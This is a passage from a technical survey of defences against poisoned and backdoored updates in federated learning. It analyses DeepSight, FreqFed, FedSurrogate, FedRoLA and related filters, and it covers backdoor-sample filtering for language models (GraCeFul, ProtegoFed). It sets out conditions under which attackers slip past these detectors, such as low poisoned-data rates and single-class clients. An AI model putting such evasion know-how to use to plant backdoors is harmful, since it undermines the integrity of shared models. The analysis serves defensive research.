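Calculating DDifs also takes up most of the method's computing time. For 100 word-prediction models with 20 million parameters each, the server took about six minutes to filter and average the updates, including 5.7 minutes to calculate DDifs. Calculating the distances between all pairs of clients took less than a second. Each model's DDifs can be calculated independently, so a server with enough processors could calculate them all at the same time.

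### Clustering first, then voting

The count alone would reject too many honest clients with narrow data and miss some attackers. DeepSight therefore groups clients that seem to have similar training data and makes one decision for each group. It forms the groups using NEUPs, DDifs and the cosine distances between the changes in clients' output biases.

| Feature | What it uses | Keeps the direction of a change | Changes if the attacker scales up its update |
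|---|---|---|---|
| NEUPs | Output weights and biases | No | No |
| DDifs | Predictions of the whole model | Yes | Yes |
| Cosine distance | Output biases | Yes | No |

Because the cosine covers only biases, it compares just ten values per client on CIFAR-10, so distance concentration is a much smaller problem than it is for a cosine between whole updates. NEUPs can confuse two clients that flip the same pair of labels in opposite directions, but the cosine can separate them because their bias changes may be opposite.

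The filter then works as follows:

1. Run HDBSCAN separately on the NEUPs, on each of the three sets of DDifs, and on the cosine distances. This gives five groupings of the same clients.
2. Turn each grouping into a matrix that has 0 for two clients in the same group and 1 for two clients in different groups.
3. Average the three DDif matrices, then average the result with the NEUP matrix and the cosine matrix.
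4. Run HDBSCAN on this final matrix.
5. Reject every cluster in which the count flags at least a third of the members.

Suppose two clients are in the same group by NEUPs, by cosine distance and by one of the three sets of DDifs. Their DDif distance is 2/3, so their final distance is (0 + 0 + 2/3)/3, or about 0.22. If they share a group in all three sets of DDifs but not by NEUPs or cosine distance, their final distance is about 0.67. Using 0 for the same group and 1 for different groups lets the server combine measurements with different units, but it discards how far apart the groups were.

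Voting can correct the count both when it flags an honest model and when it misses a poisoned one. If the count flags 3 of a cluster's 12 members, the server keeps the whole cluster. If it flags 4, the server rejects all 12, including the 8 whose counts looked normal. Rieger and colleagues chose a low threshold because the count is more likely to miss a poisoned model than to flag an honest one.

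This rule doesn't flag a client just for being unusual. A client whose user has a rare but varied vocabulary updates many output neurons, so it gets a high count and can stay even if nobody else writes like that. An honest client with one dominant label is less protected, because it stays if it joins a cluster of mostly unflagged clients, but the server will reject a whole group of honest clients with equally narrow data.

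The details are easy to get wrong in code. HDBSCAN's usual software library gives all outliers the same label, and the pseudocode for step 2 only checks whether two labels match, so a literal implementation would treat unrelated outliers as one group. Dao and colleagues found mistakes in the cluster-distance function of the DeepSight implementation in the code for an attack called 3DFed. These mistakes made the defence look much weaker than it was.

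After filtering, the server clips the remaining updates and averages them. In the last round of training, it instead averages each cluster separately, including the rejected ones, and sends each client the model for its own cluster. A poisoned update that passes the filter can then do little harm to honest clients in other clusters.

### Where the filter misses attackers

Many of DeepSight's tests use an intrusion detector for smart-home devices. The attacker wants the detector to accept traffic from Mirai, malware that takes over such devices. In the main version, 100 simulated clients have traffic from a smart weather station, and 25 of them are malicious.

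On this task, Rieger and colleagues varied the attackers' learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0000001 and their passes through the data from 1 to 100, and let up to 45% of clients be malicious. DeepSight classified every client correctly. Reducing the poisoned-data rate (PDR), however, defeated the filter:

- At a PDR of 5%, it recognized none of the poisoned updates.
- At 8% and 10%, it missed 6 of the 25.

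DeepSight rejected no honest clients in these tests. At PDRs of 8% and 10%, the malicious updates it missed were in clusters with honest ones, and their counts were too high for the server to flag them. Backdoor accuracy was still 0% at every PDR, which Rieger and colleagues attribute to clipping.

The way the count works may explain why detection fails so abruptly. Suppose a model has 1,000 labels and an honest client changes 200 of the output neurons, each with an energy of 1, so its count is 200. An attacker has the same ordinary data plus a backdoor that gives one more neuron an energy of 20. Neurons then need an energy above 2 to count, so the attacker's count is 1. If the backdoor's energy is only 8, the limit drops to 0.8 and the count is 201, slightly higher than the honest client's. Halving the attack data could be enough to move the attacker's count from 1 to 201.

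The filter also fails when every client has images of only one class. On CIFAR-10 with 100 such clients, 20 of them malicious, DeepSight detected no attackers. Each client's count is at least 1 because its largest NEUP always exceeds its own threshold, and here all the counts are probably close to that minimum. If the median count is 1, the boundary is 0.5, and no client can score below it. For the same reason, the server rejected no honest clients. Clipping and the final averaging step still reduced backdoor accuracy from 100% to 0%, and main-task accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 92.2% without an attack.

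DeepSight's ordinary CIFAR-10 test gave a similar result, although its clients had a mixture of classes (an iid rate of 0.7). The attack made the model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. DeepSight reduced backdoor accuracy from 100% to 0%. However, 80% of the accepted models came from honest clients, which matches the share of honest clients overall, and the paper gives no precision figure, so the server evidently rejected nobody. The result therefore supports DeepSight's later steps rather than its features. On handwritten digits, by contrast, the filter found every malicious client without a false positive.

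Results were better on 24 types of smart-home device, but the filter missed some poisoned models on six of them, and on one, the Ednet Gateway, it missed every poisoned model. Honest clients there had an average count of 57, and most of the poisoned models scored slightly above the boundary of 29. Backdoor accuracy was 0% on all 24 device types, though on three of them the attack had failed even without a defence.

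These tests also suggest that clipping lowers main-task accuracy. For one smart light bulb, accuracy was 100% without a defence and 83.7% with DeepSight. Every model the filter rejected was poisoned, so wrongly rejected clients can't explain the drop.

### How filtering and clipping share the work

An attacker can also keep its labels varied by planting several backdoors at once. Rieger and colleagues simulated this by making the detector accept traffic from 1 to 13 phases of a Mirai attack. They used a PDR of 65% and averaged the backdoor accuracy after ten rounds over nine device types.

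| Phases of Mirai | No defence | Clipping only | Filtering only | Full DeepSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 87.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 80.3% | 56.2% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 48.2% | 31.2% | 41.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 41.7% | 13.9% | 30.4% | 0.3% |
| 13 | 43.9% | 11.5% | 42.9% | 1.1% |

With one phase, the training data are narrow and the filter stops the attack completely. Clipping alone barely helps, because a simple backdoor needs only a small change to the model. With 13 phases, filtering alone has almost no effect, while clipping alone removes most of the attack. A complex backdoor requires a long update even before the attacker scales it, so clipping shortens it considerably. The 13-phase attack is also harder to carry out, as the figures without a defence show.

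At three phases, neither filtering nor clipping works well alone, but the full system almost eliminates the backdoor. One reason is that their effects multiply. Suppose 25 of 100 clients are malicious and each multiplies its update by 4, which gives the average the backdoor at full strength. If clipping exactly undoes the scaling, the strength drops to 25/100, or 25%. If the filter instead removes 19 of the malicious clients, 6 remain among 81 clients, and the strength is 6 × 4/81, or about 30%. With both defenses, it is 6/81, or about 7%.

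This doesn't fully explain the last row, where filtering alone does almost nothing and clipping alone leaves 11.5%, but the full system leaves only 1.1%. Averaging each cluster separately in the last round may explain some of the difference, because the clustering can separate malicious clients from honest ones even when the count flags too few to reject them. Rieger and colleagues don't test the separate averaging alone, so its contribution is unknown.

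### Independent tests on CIFAR-10

Later benchmarks have not reproduced DeepSight's success on images. *BackDFL* adapted it to training without a central server, where each of 20 clients filters updates from its ten neighbours. On IID CIFAR-10 data, the least accurate honest client reached only about 81% accuracy, the lowest result among 13 defences under all three attacks tested. The backdoor's success rate at the worst-affected honest client averaged 45% across those attacks and two image datasets. But DeepSight's features rely on clients starting from the same model, which they don't do in this benchmark.

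Dao and colleagues kept the central server and the shared model, and tested DeepSight on non-IID CIFAR-10 data. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and 10 randomly chosen clients took part in each round. About 31% of each malicious client's data contained a fixed pixel trigger. In rounds with at least one malicious client, DeepSight's recall was 10.4% and its precision was 6.7%. Rejecting clients at random would have given a precision of about 15%. If the figures pool all such rounds, DeepSight rejected about a quarter of the honest clients and only a tenth of the malicious ones.

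Backdoor accuracy was 68.2%, compared with 58.2% under plain averaging, so the rest of the defence did not make up for the missed attackers. The label mixes may explain the result. Honest clients in this test often have one or two dominant classes, while more than two thirds of a malicious client's training data is still its own ordinary data. An honest client can therefore easily have the narrower mix, in which case the count flags it first. Ten clients per round are also very few for HDBSCAN to cluster, since an attacker may be the only one of its kind.

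## What do FreqFed's frequency coefficients measure?

FreqFed treats a model's weights as a signal, like a sound recording, and compares clients by the signal's low frequencies. Fereidooni and colleagues argue that poisoning changes these frequencies regardless of the type of attack or how much clients' data differ. Unlike DeepSight, FreqFed makes no assumption about clients' labels.

### From a model to a vector of frequencies

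The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of cosine waves. For $n$ weights $w_0,\dots,w_{n-1}$, the standard orthonormal version gives the wave with frequency $k$ the coefficient

$$X_k=\alpha_k\sum_{m=0}^{n-1}w_m\cos\left(\frac{\pi(2m+1)k}{2n}\right),\qquad \alpha_0=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}},\quad \alpha_k=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}\ \text{ for } k\geq1$$

$X_0$ is proportional to the average weight. $X_1$ is large if the weights rise or fall steadily from one end of the list to the other, and the highest-frequency coefficients measure how much neighbouring weights alternate. The two-dimensional DCT applies the formula to every row of a matrix and then to every column of the result, so each coefficient has a vertical frequency $i$ and a horizontal frequency $j$.

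In each round, FreqFed's server does the following:

1. Arrange each client's weights as an $n\times n$ matrix and apply the two-dimensional DCT.
2. Keep only the coefficients with $i+j\leq n/2$, and put them in a vector.
3. Compute the cosine distance between every pair of these vectors.
4. Run HDBSCAN on the distances and select the largest cluster.
5. Average the original models of the clients in that cluster.

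The coefficients in step 2 form a triangle in one corner of the matrix and make up about an eighth of its entries. For the image classifier with 2.7 million weights, the matrix has a side of about 1,643, and the server keeps about 338,000 coefficients. For the word-prediction model with 20 million weights, it keeps about 2.5 million. These vectors are still far longer than the list of ten NEUPs that DeepSight computes for the same kind of image classifier.

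Fereidooni and colleagues don't explain how they turn a network's layers, which have different shapes, into one square matrix, and their paper doesn't link to code that would show how. A server could join all the layers into one long list and cut it into rows, or it could transform each layer separately. The choice affects the result. If the rows are 1,643 weights long, vertical neighbours in the matrix are 1,643 places apart in the list, and making each row one weight longer would give almost every weight different vertical neighbours.

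The constants in the paper's DCT formula also differ from the standard ones, probably because of a misprint. If used as printed, they would shrink most coefficients in the first row and column by an extra factor of about 800 for the image classifier, making them negligible.

### The full transform preserves every distance

Let $C$ be the matrix that performs the DCT, so that it turns a vector of weights $w$ into $Cw$. With the standard constants, $C^{\mathsf T}C$ is the identity matrix, and for any two clients' weights $w$ and $w'$

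$$\lVert Cw-Cw'\rVert^2=(w-w')^{\mathsf T}C^{\mathsf T}C\,(w-w')=\lVert w-w'\rVert^2$$

Dot products, and therefore angles, stay the same for the same reason. The two-dimensional DCT also has this property because it applies the transform along the rows and then along the columns. If the server kept every coefficient, its table of distances would be identical to one computed from the weights, and HDBSCAN would find the same clusters.

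Huang and Yang (2026), who propose *TASER*, a defence for drones that train a model together, conclude from this that FreqFed is no real improvement on FLAME, which clusters untransformed models. Their argument is incomplete because FreqFed discards seven eighths of the coefficients, and the distances between models can be quite different when computed from the rest. They also didn't test FLAME. But they are right that the transform alone adds nothing, so any advantage must come from which coefficients the server discards.

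FreqFed applies the same linear projection to every client's weights in every round. The server chooses this projection before it receives any updates.

A list of four weights is enough to show what this does. Here are the coefficients for (4, 3, 2, 1) and for the same values in a different order:

| Weights | $X_0$ | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Energy in the two lowest frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
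| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5.00 | 2.23 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 99.9% |
| 4, 1, 3, 2 | 5.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.85 | 85.3% |

Energy here means the sum of squares, which is 30 for both lists before and after the transform. The squared distance between the lists is 6 whether the server computes it from the weights or from all four coefficients. It falls to 2.15 if the server uses just the two lowest-frequency coefficients.

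A filter that keeps only the two lowest coefficients can't distinguish the list (5, 2, 1, 2) from (4, 3, 2, 1), because those coefficients are exactly the same for both.

### The order of the neurons is mostly arbitrary

Suppose the four numbers are the weights that connect four hidden neurons to an output neuron. Rearranging the hidden neurons, along with all their connections, doesn't change the network's predictions. But it can reorder the weights from (4, 3, 2, 1) to (4, 1, 3, 2), which lowers the share of energy in the two lowest frequencies from 99.9% to 85.3%.

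Even this understates the effect, because the average doesn't depend on the order and holds 25 of the 30 units of energy. Of the remaining 5 units, $X_1$ holds 99.5% in one order and 11.7% in the other. In a real layer, positive and negative weights often nearly cancel, so the average would hold much less of the energy.

Clients can be compared fairly even though the order of the neurons is arbitrary. The server sends every client the same model, and local training doesn't rearrange its neurons, so each coefficient measures the same combination of weights for every client. However, a different order at the start of training would produce different coefficients, and the filter might reject different clients.

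Some of the order is meaningful. In an image network, neighbouring weights within a small filter apply to neighbouring pixels, so smooth patterns there may well mean something. The weights of one output neuron also tend to move together, because their gradient is $(p_c-y_c)h$. If all the activations in $h$ are positive, a given image moves all these weights in the same direction, whatever the order of the hidden neurons.

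### FreqFed compares weights, not updates

Fereidooni and colleagues write about model updates, but their algorithm transforms the weights that clients submit. Let $A$ be the projection onto the low frequencies. The vector for client $i$ is then

$$F_i=AW_i=AG_t+A\Delta_i$$

The first term is the same for everyone. As with whole models, cosine distance behaves much like squared Euclidean distance when the global model is much longer than the updates:

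$$1-\cos\theta_{ij}\approx\frac{\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert AG_t\rVert^2}$$

where $u_i$ is the part of $A\Delta_i$ at right angles to $AG_t$. The filter therefore ignores any part of an update that merely scales the low frequencies of the global model up or down.

Scaled updates, however, stand out. Suppose 30 of 100 clients are malicious and multiply their updates by 100/30, or about 3.3, to undo the averaging. If all updates had length $r$ before scaling and were at right angles to each other, the squared distance is $2r^2$ between two honest clients' updates and about $12r^2$ between an honest and a malicious client's. Cosine distances between honest and malicious clients' models are therefore about six times as large as those between honest clients' models. The projection shrinks both distances, but their ratio should stay about the same unless the projection affects honest and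 malicious updates differently.

This could explain part of FreqFed's success. Many of its tests use constrain-and-scale, an attack in which the malicious client trains its model to resemble honest ones and then scales up the update. Fereidooni and colleagues don't report the scaling factor. If it was large, whole-model cosine distances might have been enough to find the attackers.

### Two reasons for choosing low frequencies

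Fereidooni and colleagues base their choice on two claims from earlier research. One is that most of the energy in a model's weights is at low frequencies. Whether this is true depends on how the weights are arranged, as the four-weight example shows. It can't be true of a new network whose weights are independent random numbers, because the DCT spreads their energy almost evenly across frequencies, leaving about an eighth of it in the low-frequency triangle.

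But even if the claim holds for trained models, it may not hold for updates, which the filter has to separate. Most of the energy in a submitted model comes from the global model, which all clients share, and an update can have little low-frequency energy even if the global model has a lot. High energy doesn't necessarily help the filter either, since it may come from differences between honest clients.

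The other claim is that networks learn low frequencies before high ones. Fereidooni and colleagues add in their conference slides that high frequencies change mostly late in training, after the model has converged. This would be a good reason to concentrate on low frequencies if "frequency" meant the same thing in this claim as it does for FreqFed's coefficients.

In research on how networks learn, frequency describes the function that the network approximates. The output of a low-frequency function changes slowly as the input changes. If the target is $\sin x+\sin 10x$, for example, the claim is that the network fits $\sin x$ before $\sin 10x$. In FreqFed, a low frequency is a pattern that changes slowly from one position in the weight matrix to the next. Reordering the hidden neurons changes these patterns but not the function, so a network that computes a smooth function doesn't necessarily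 have smoothly varying weights.

Fereidooni and colleagues confuse the two meanings of frequency in their speech experiment. The attacker adds a trigger to the low frequencies of an audio recording, and the researchers argue that this makes the poisoned model differ from honest ones in the low frequencies of its weights. FreqFed reduced backdoor accuracy from 84.7% to 0% in a test with 49% poisoned data, but there is no obvious reason why a low-frequency sound should produce a smooth pattern across positions in a matrix, and the filter may have worked for some other reason.

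Huang and Yang also doubt that low frequencies are the best ones for detecting malicious clients. They recorded which frequencies had high energy in the gradients of 50 clean and 50 malicious clients over 400 rounds. When the attackers aligned their gradients with those of the main task, the energy in the malicious gradients was concentrated at middle frequencies. Huang and Yang attribute this to a stealthy attacker's need to imitate honest clients at low frequencies and avoid conspicuous changes at high ones.

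Their result doesn't show how much of the signal FreqFed would discard, because they apply a one-dimensional DCT to all weights in a single list, and a middle frequency in that transform has no exact equivalent in FreqFed's matrix. Their result also depends on the same arbitrary order.

### How much could discarding coefficients help?

The earlier formula, $q\sqrt{d/k}$, estimates an attacker's visibility, where $q$ is the share of the squared malicious shift that the filter keeps. It applies here too because noise that is independent and equally strong in every weight is also independent and equally strong in every DCT coefficient. FreqFed keeps an eighth of the coefficients, so the estimate is about $2.8q$.

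| Share of the squared shift at low frequencies | Effect on visibility |
|---|---|
| 12.5% (no relation to the order of the weights) | × 0.35 |
| 35% | × 1 |
| 50% | × 1.4 |
| 100% | × 2.8 |

The attacker therefore becomes easier to detect only if low frequencies hold more than about 35% of the squared shift. Even in the best case, the shift of 30 in a million coordinates would rise only from 0.3 standard deviations to 0.9, whereas knowing exactly which 1,000 weights contained the shift raised it to 10.

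FreqFed represents localized changes poorly. A change to a single weight spreads over all frequencies, so FreqFed typically keeps about an eighth of its energy. It keeps more of the change from label flipping if the server stores each neuron's weights side by side. If an output neuron's 500 weights all move by the same amount, the change is smooth in the horizontal direction but not in the vertical one, and FreqFed keeps roughly half of its energy. Because activations vary, the weights move by different amounts, and the real share probably lies between an eighth and a half. Label flipping could therefore become slightly more or less visible, whereas a filter that uses the output neuron's weights directly keeps the whole change in that neuron.

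Real noise is also uneven. If honest clients differ from one another mainly at high frequencies, discarding those frequencies could help far more than the table suggests. A researcher could check this by measuring the fraction of the squared distance that lies in the triangle, both between two honest clients and between an honest and a malicious client, but Fereidooni and colleagues report neither fraction.

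### FreqFed's own results

FreqFed's reported results are nearly perfect. Fereidooni and colleagues tested three untargeted attacks with 49% of clients malicious and an iid rate of 0.7. The malicious clients changed labels at random, sent random updates, or used an optimised attack that raised the model's error while staying within a chosen distance of honest models. EMNIST is a set of handwritten letters and digits.

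| Dataset | Attack | Main-task accuracy, no attack | No defence | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random labels | 77.3% | 35.8% | 77.1% |
| | Random updates | 77.0% | 31.2% | 77.0% |
| | Optimised | 77.2% | 10.0% | 77.1% |
| MNIST | Random labels | 98.6% | 50.8% | 97.8% |
| | Random updates | 98.7% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| | Optimised | 98.6% | 44.5% | 98.3% |
| EMNIST | Random labels | 81.3% | 13.4% | 81.2% |
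| | Random updates | 81.4% | 23.1% | 81.2% |
| | Optimised | 81.4% | 4.9% | 81.3% |

Random updates are the weakest test, because distances between whole updates can also reveal them if the noise is strong. The optimised attack is a stronger test because it limits the distance that a simpler filter would measure.

For backdoors on CIFAR-10, 30% of clients were malicious, half of their data was poisoned, and the iid rate was 0.9.

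| Backdoor | Backdoor accuracy, no attack | No defence | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Pixel pattern, planted with 3DFed | 9.9% | 94.6% | 10.4% |
| Cars in front of striped backgrounds | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Rare natural images | 4.2% | 73.4% | 4.1% |
| Several pixel patterns | 0.0% | 97.6% | 0.0% |
| One pattern divided among clients | 0.4% | 93.8% | 0.4% |

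Main-task accuracy was within 0.2 points of its level without an attack in all six tests. FreqFed also reduced backdoor accuracy to 0% in a word-prediction test and in all 15 combinations of graph dataset and network that Fereidooni and colleagues tried.

The filter reportedly still worked at an iid rate of 0, where each client has only one class. This is surprising because the output-layer gradients of honest clients formed ten separate groups when Jebreel and colleagues tested single-digit clients. If FreqFed's 70 honest clients split up the same way, the 30 malicious clients could easily form the largest cluster, and the server would keep them. Fereidooni and colleagues suggest that honest clients stay together because they all strengthen the same task, while poisoned models learn something new. The large distances produced by scaling might also explain the result.

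In all the tests listed in the conference slides, the filter rejected every malicious client and kept every honest one. These perfect scores support the method as a whole, but they make it hard to tell which part was responsible. Some of the slides' accuracies also differ from the paper's. For random labels on CIFAR-10, for example, FreqFed's main-task accuracy is 81.9% in the slides and 77.1% in the paper, although the accuracy without a defence is the same in both.

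### A random projection would be a useful control

One test is to replace the low-frequency projection with a random one that keeps the same number of values. With 338,000 values, a random projection reproduces each squared distance, after rescaling, to within about 0.24%. If distances between honest clients vary by several per cent, as they do when the effective dimension is in the hundreds, this error is small by comparison, and the server would form almost the same clusters as it would from whole models.

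If FreqFed clearly outperformed the random projection, its low frequencies would have to contain something useful. If both worked equally well, the DCT would be a computationally heavy way to shorten the vectors. A related control applies the same shuffle to every client's weights before the DCT, which destroys any smooth patterns but leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

The FreqFed paper doesn't report either control, or a version of FreqFed without the DCT. It compares FreqFed with FLAME, but FLAME also clips updates and adds noise, so differences in their results could have several causes.

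Other researchers have run few tests of FreqFed, and their results are less favourable. Huang and Yang tested it with 200 clients, 40 of them malicious, and drew 10 at random in each of 100 rounds. FreqFed did better than most of the other defences, but backdoor accuracy rose sharply after any round in which it selected a cluster with many attackers. Random selection makes some of these failures likely, because in about three rounds out of 100, honest clients lack the majority that FreqFed relies on.

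*Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) reports that an attack that kept its updates close to honest ones misled FreqFed in most of the first 180 rounds, but the 3DFed attack couldn't evade it. The benchmark by Dao and colleagues compares six detectors under common conditions but doesn't include FreqFed.

### Frequencies of training examples in language models

Recent work on language models also uses the DCT, but to filter training examples instead of clients. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes GraCeFul, which searches a dataset for poisoned question-and-answer pairs before training. For each example, GraCeFul computes the gradient of the model's output layer, applies a two-dimensional DCT and keeps the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction. That leaves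 1/64 of the coefficients, or about 2 million for Llama-2-7B. GraCeFul then reduces these to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, splits the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one.

Wu and colleagues found that these features separated poisoned from clean examples better than the model's last hidden states, which an earlier method uses. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the DCT, because gradients and hidden states differ in much more than the transform. The order of the weights also matters here, and neighbouring rows of the output layer correspond to vocabulary entries that needn't have related meanings.

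Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, bring the idea to federated learning, with a different threat in mind. All clients are honest, but they have unknowingly collected poisoned examples from outside users. Each client inspects its own data before training begins:

1. It computes the gradient of each training example for one small matrix in the model's last transformer layer, and applies the two-dimensional DCT.
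2. It reduces the coefficients to two numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep nearby points close together, and clusters the examples.
3. It sends the server the average coefficients of its largest cluster.
4. The server clusters these averages and returns the centre of the largest group.
5. The client adds that centre to its own examples, clusters them again and keeps only the cluster that contains it.

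The shared centre helps clients whose data are mostly poisoned, because their largest cluster is the poisoned one. With 25 clients and 10% of each client's data poisoned, ProtegoFed found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples. It reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack.

FreqFed did poorly in the same tests. On one set of questions with a word trigger, attacks succeeded 98.2% of the time with FreqFed and 98.1% with no defence. But every client had the same share of poisoned data, so there was no malicious minority for any representation to separate from the honest clients, and the result isn't evidence against FreqFed's frequency coefficients.

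ProtegoFed's success isn't evidence for using frequency coefficients either. Its equations keep every coefficient, and the complete DCT preserves all distances between examples. UMAP works from those distances, so it should give essentially the same result with the untransformed gradients. The server's averages would also represent the same points, because the order of averaging and transforming doesn't affect the result.

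The choice of layer, however, made a large difference. When Zhao and colleagues used the corresponding matrix from the first of the model's 32 transformer layers, ProtegoFed found 28% of the poisoned examples. It found 82% with the matrix from a middle layer and all of them with the matrix from the last layer.

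## Can a few chosen layers stand in for the whole model?

The choice of layer matters for filters that compare clients, as it did for ProtegoFed. Comparing only part of the model excludes noise from the other parameters, but it also misses the attack if the attack is in those parameters.

The formula $q\sqrt{d/k}$ shows how well the layers must be chosen. Suppose a model has ten layers of equal size and noise. Keeping one layer works better than using the whole update only if that layer holds at least 32% of the squared malicious shift, and at best it makes the attacker 3.2 times as visible. If the server keeps five layers, they must hold at least 71% of the squared shift, and the attacker becomes at most 1.4 times as visible.

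### Choosing single parameters

Shen, Tople and Saxena introduced this kind of selection in 2016 with Auror, which examines each parameter separately:

1. Split the clients into two clusters by their values for that parameter.
2. Keep the parameter if the two cluster centres are far enough apart.
3. Reject clients that fall in the smaller cluster for most of the parameters kept.

Auror works well against attacks that move individual parameters a long way, as label flipping does in the output layer, but much less well against attacks spread thinly over many parameters. If 20 of 100 clients share the shift of 30, spread over 1,000 of a million coordinates, each altered coordinate moves by just under one standard deviation. Splitting pure noise into two clusters puts their centres about 1.6 standard deviations apart, and the attack widens this gap only to about 1.7. Many of the 999,000 untouched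 coordinates have wider gaps by chance. If the server keeps the 1,000 coordinates with the widest gaps, only about 20 of them will be ones the attacker altered. Those 20 account for 2% of the squared shift, so the attack is harder to detect than in the whole update.

Selecting whole layers avoids part of this problem, because a score for a layer combines many small changes.

### Choosing layers where clients disagree

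Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, choose layers again in every round. They reason that malicious clients push certain layers towards the backdoor while honest clients don't, so clients should disagree most about the direction of those layers. For each layer $\ell$, the server computes the mean cosine distance over all pairs of $N$ clients and divides it by the median over all layers:

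$$d_\ell=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\cos\theta_{ij}^{\ell}\right),\qquad \tilde d_\ell=\frac{d_\ell}{\operatorname{median}(d)}$$

A layer counts as critical if $\tilde d_\ell$ exceeds $1+\sigma\cdot\text{MAD}$, where MAD is the median distance of the scores from their median and $\sigma$ sets the strictness. In the experiments, the server instead takes the five layers with the highest scores. It joins each client's updates for those layers into one vector, computes cosine distances between the vectors, runs HDBSCAN and provisionally trusts the largest cluster.

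A second stage corrects the result. It scores each client on a fixed set of middle and late layers, averages the scores over rounds, removes outliers from the trusted cluster and readmits some suspects. The server keeps the remaining suspects but replaces their critical layers with those of the most similar trusted client and gives the result a weight of 0.3.

The tests used 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, with non-IID data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5). Each malicious client put a small square in 30% of its images. The attackers either all used the full trigger, divided it among themselves, or used Neurotoxin. Each cell gives the share of malicious clients caught, then the share of honest clients wrongly flagged.

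| Dataset | Full trigger | Divided trigger | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% / 1.1% | 100% / 1.1% | 99.5% / 1.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% / 1.1% | 99.8% / 1.2% | 100% / 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.8% / 9.1% | 99.5% / 5.2% | 99.0% / 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.3% / 5.9% | 99.8% / 2.3% | 98.8% / 7.9% |

Attacks never succeeded more than 2.1% of the time. Average main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.7%, compared with 90.1% for plain averaging. FLAME, which clusters whole models, also caught nearly every attacker but flagged about 32% of honest clients on all four datasets. AlignIns caught only about a third of the attackers on CIFAR-10 and flagged more than 40% of honest clients. In Abacha and colleagues' own figures, FoolsGold did better than their method on both measures against Neurotoxin on CIFAR-100, catching 99.8% of attackers and flagging 1.0% of honest clients. This contradicts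 their claim to the lowest false positive rate in every test.

### How much of this comes from the layers?

These are good results for the whole system, but they give little evidence about layer selection. The low false positive rate seems to come mostly from the second stage. When Abacha and colleagues set that stage's threshold so that it readmitted few suspects, the system flagged 24.7% of honest clients on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.7% in the same test at the chosen threshold. Clustering on the selected layers without the second stage may therefore be only slightly better than FLAME.

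The score may explain why. With 4 malicious clients among 20, there are 120 honest pairs, 64 mixed pairs and only 6 malicious pairs. Suppose honest clients have an average cosine of 0.5 in some layer. If an attack lowers the cosine of mixed pairs to 0.2 and raises that of malicious pairs to 0.8, the layer's distance score rises from 0.50 to 0.59. Another layer, which the attack doesn't affect but where honest clients have an average cosine of 0.3, scores 0.70 and ranks higher. The server may therefore select the layers where honest clients differ most, which are the worst for protecting honest clients with unusual data. Dividing by the median doesn't help, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

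Five layers can also hold most of a model's parameters. In the standard ResNet-18, the five largest layers hold almost 80% of them, while the five smallest convolutional or output layers hold less than 1%. The possible reduction in noise therefore depends heavily on which layers the server picks, and Abacha and colleagues don't report which ones it picked. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they used a network with only four layers. Unless their code counts weights and biases separately, taking the top five keeps the entire model, so the experiments on those two datasets don't test selection.

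In each round, the attackers also trained for five passes through their data and the honest clients for two. This setup follows earlier work on backdoors, but it gives any filter an extra difference to detect.

Yan, Wang and colleagues describe an earlier method, FedRoLA, in *Robust Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning via Layer-based Aggregation* (2024). In each selected layer, FedRoLA gives every client a similarity score and flags those with unusually high scores. The threshold for each layer starts at 0.9 and drops in steps of 0.1 until at least one client is flagged, but FedRoLA ignores any threshold that flags half the clients or more. Each flag counts as one vote to reject the client. The server first rejects only clients flagged in every selected layer. If there are none, it lowers the required number of votes by one and tries again.

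Voting keeps a large layer from outweighing a small one. When FedSurrogate joins layers into one vector, by contrast, a convolutional layer with 2.4 million parameters can easily outweigh an output layer with 5,000. But FedRoLA keeps lowering its thresholds until it flags at least one client, so it will tend to flag honest clients when nobody is attacking. To limit the damage, it records how often it has flagged each client and lowers the influence of those it flags most.

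Yan and colleagues report that FedRoLA caught 92.8% of malicious clients and flagged 6.4% of honest ones, compared with averages of 67.3% and 33.4% for other defences. They tested five untargeted attacks, so the figures aren't directly comparable with FedSurrogate's. FedRoLA improved accuracy modestly. On CIFAR-10, the better of two versions reached 60.4% to 61.0%, compared with 59.1% to 60.0% for FLTrust, a defence that needs clean data on the server.

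### The layers a backdoor needs and the layers where it shows

Abacha and colleagues justify layer selection by saying that backdoors concentrate in a few layers. The best support comes from the LP attack, in which the attacker swaps layers between a clean and a backdoored model to find which ones the backdoor depends on, then poisons only those. Against LP on CIFAR-10, FedSurrogate detected 95.5% of attackers, its lowest detection rate on that dataset, and wrongly flagged 16.4% of honest clients. On CIFAR-100, it detected 99.8% of attackers and wrongly flagged 1.8% of honest clients.

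A few layers can be enough to carry a backdoor if the attacker deliberately confines it to them. An ordinary attacker may also change other layers, and its update may look most unusual elsewhere. When Jebreel and colleagues trained one client with and without false labels, most of the change caused by the false labels was outside the output layer, but the change was much easier to see in that layer.

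A filter needs layers where the malicious change is large compared with the differences between honest clients. Swapping layers within one client's model can't measure those differences.

### Language models and small adapters

Output-layer detectors are hard to apply to large language models because the vocabulary makes that layer very large. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 vocabulary entries with 4,096 weights each, so its output layer has about 525 million weights. In many federated systems, the clients also don't train this layer, so the server receives no change to it.

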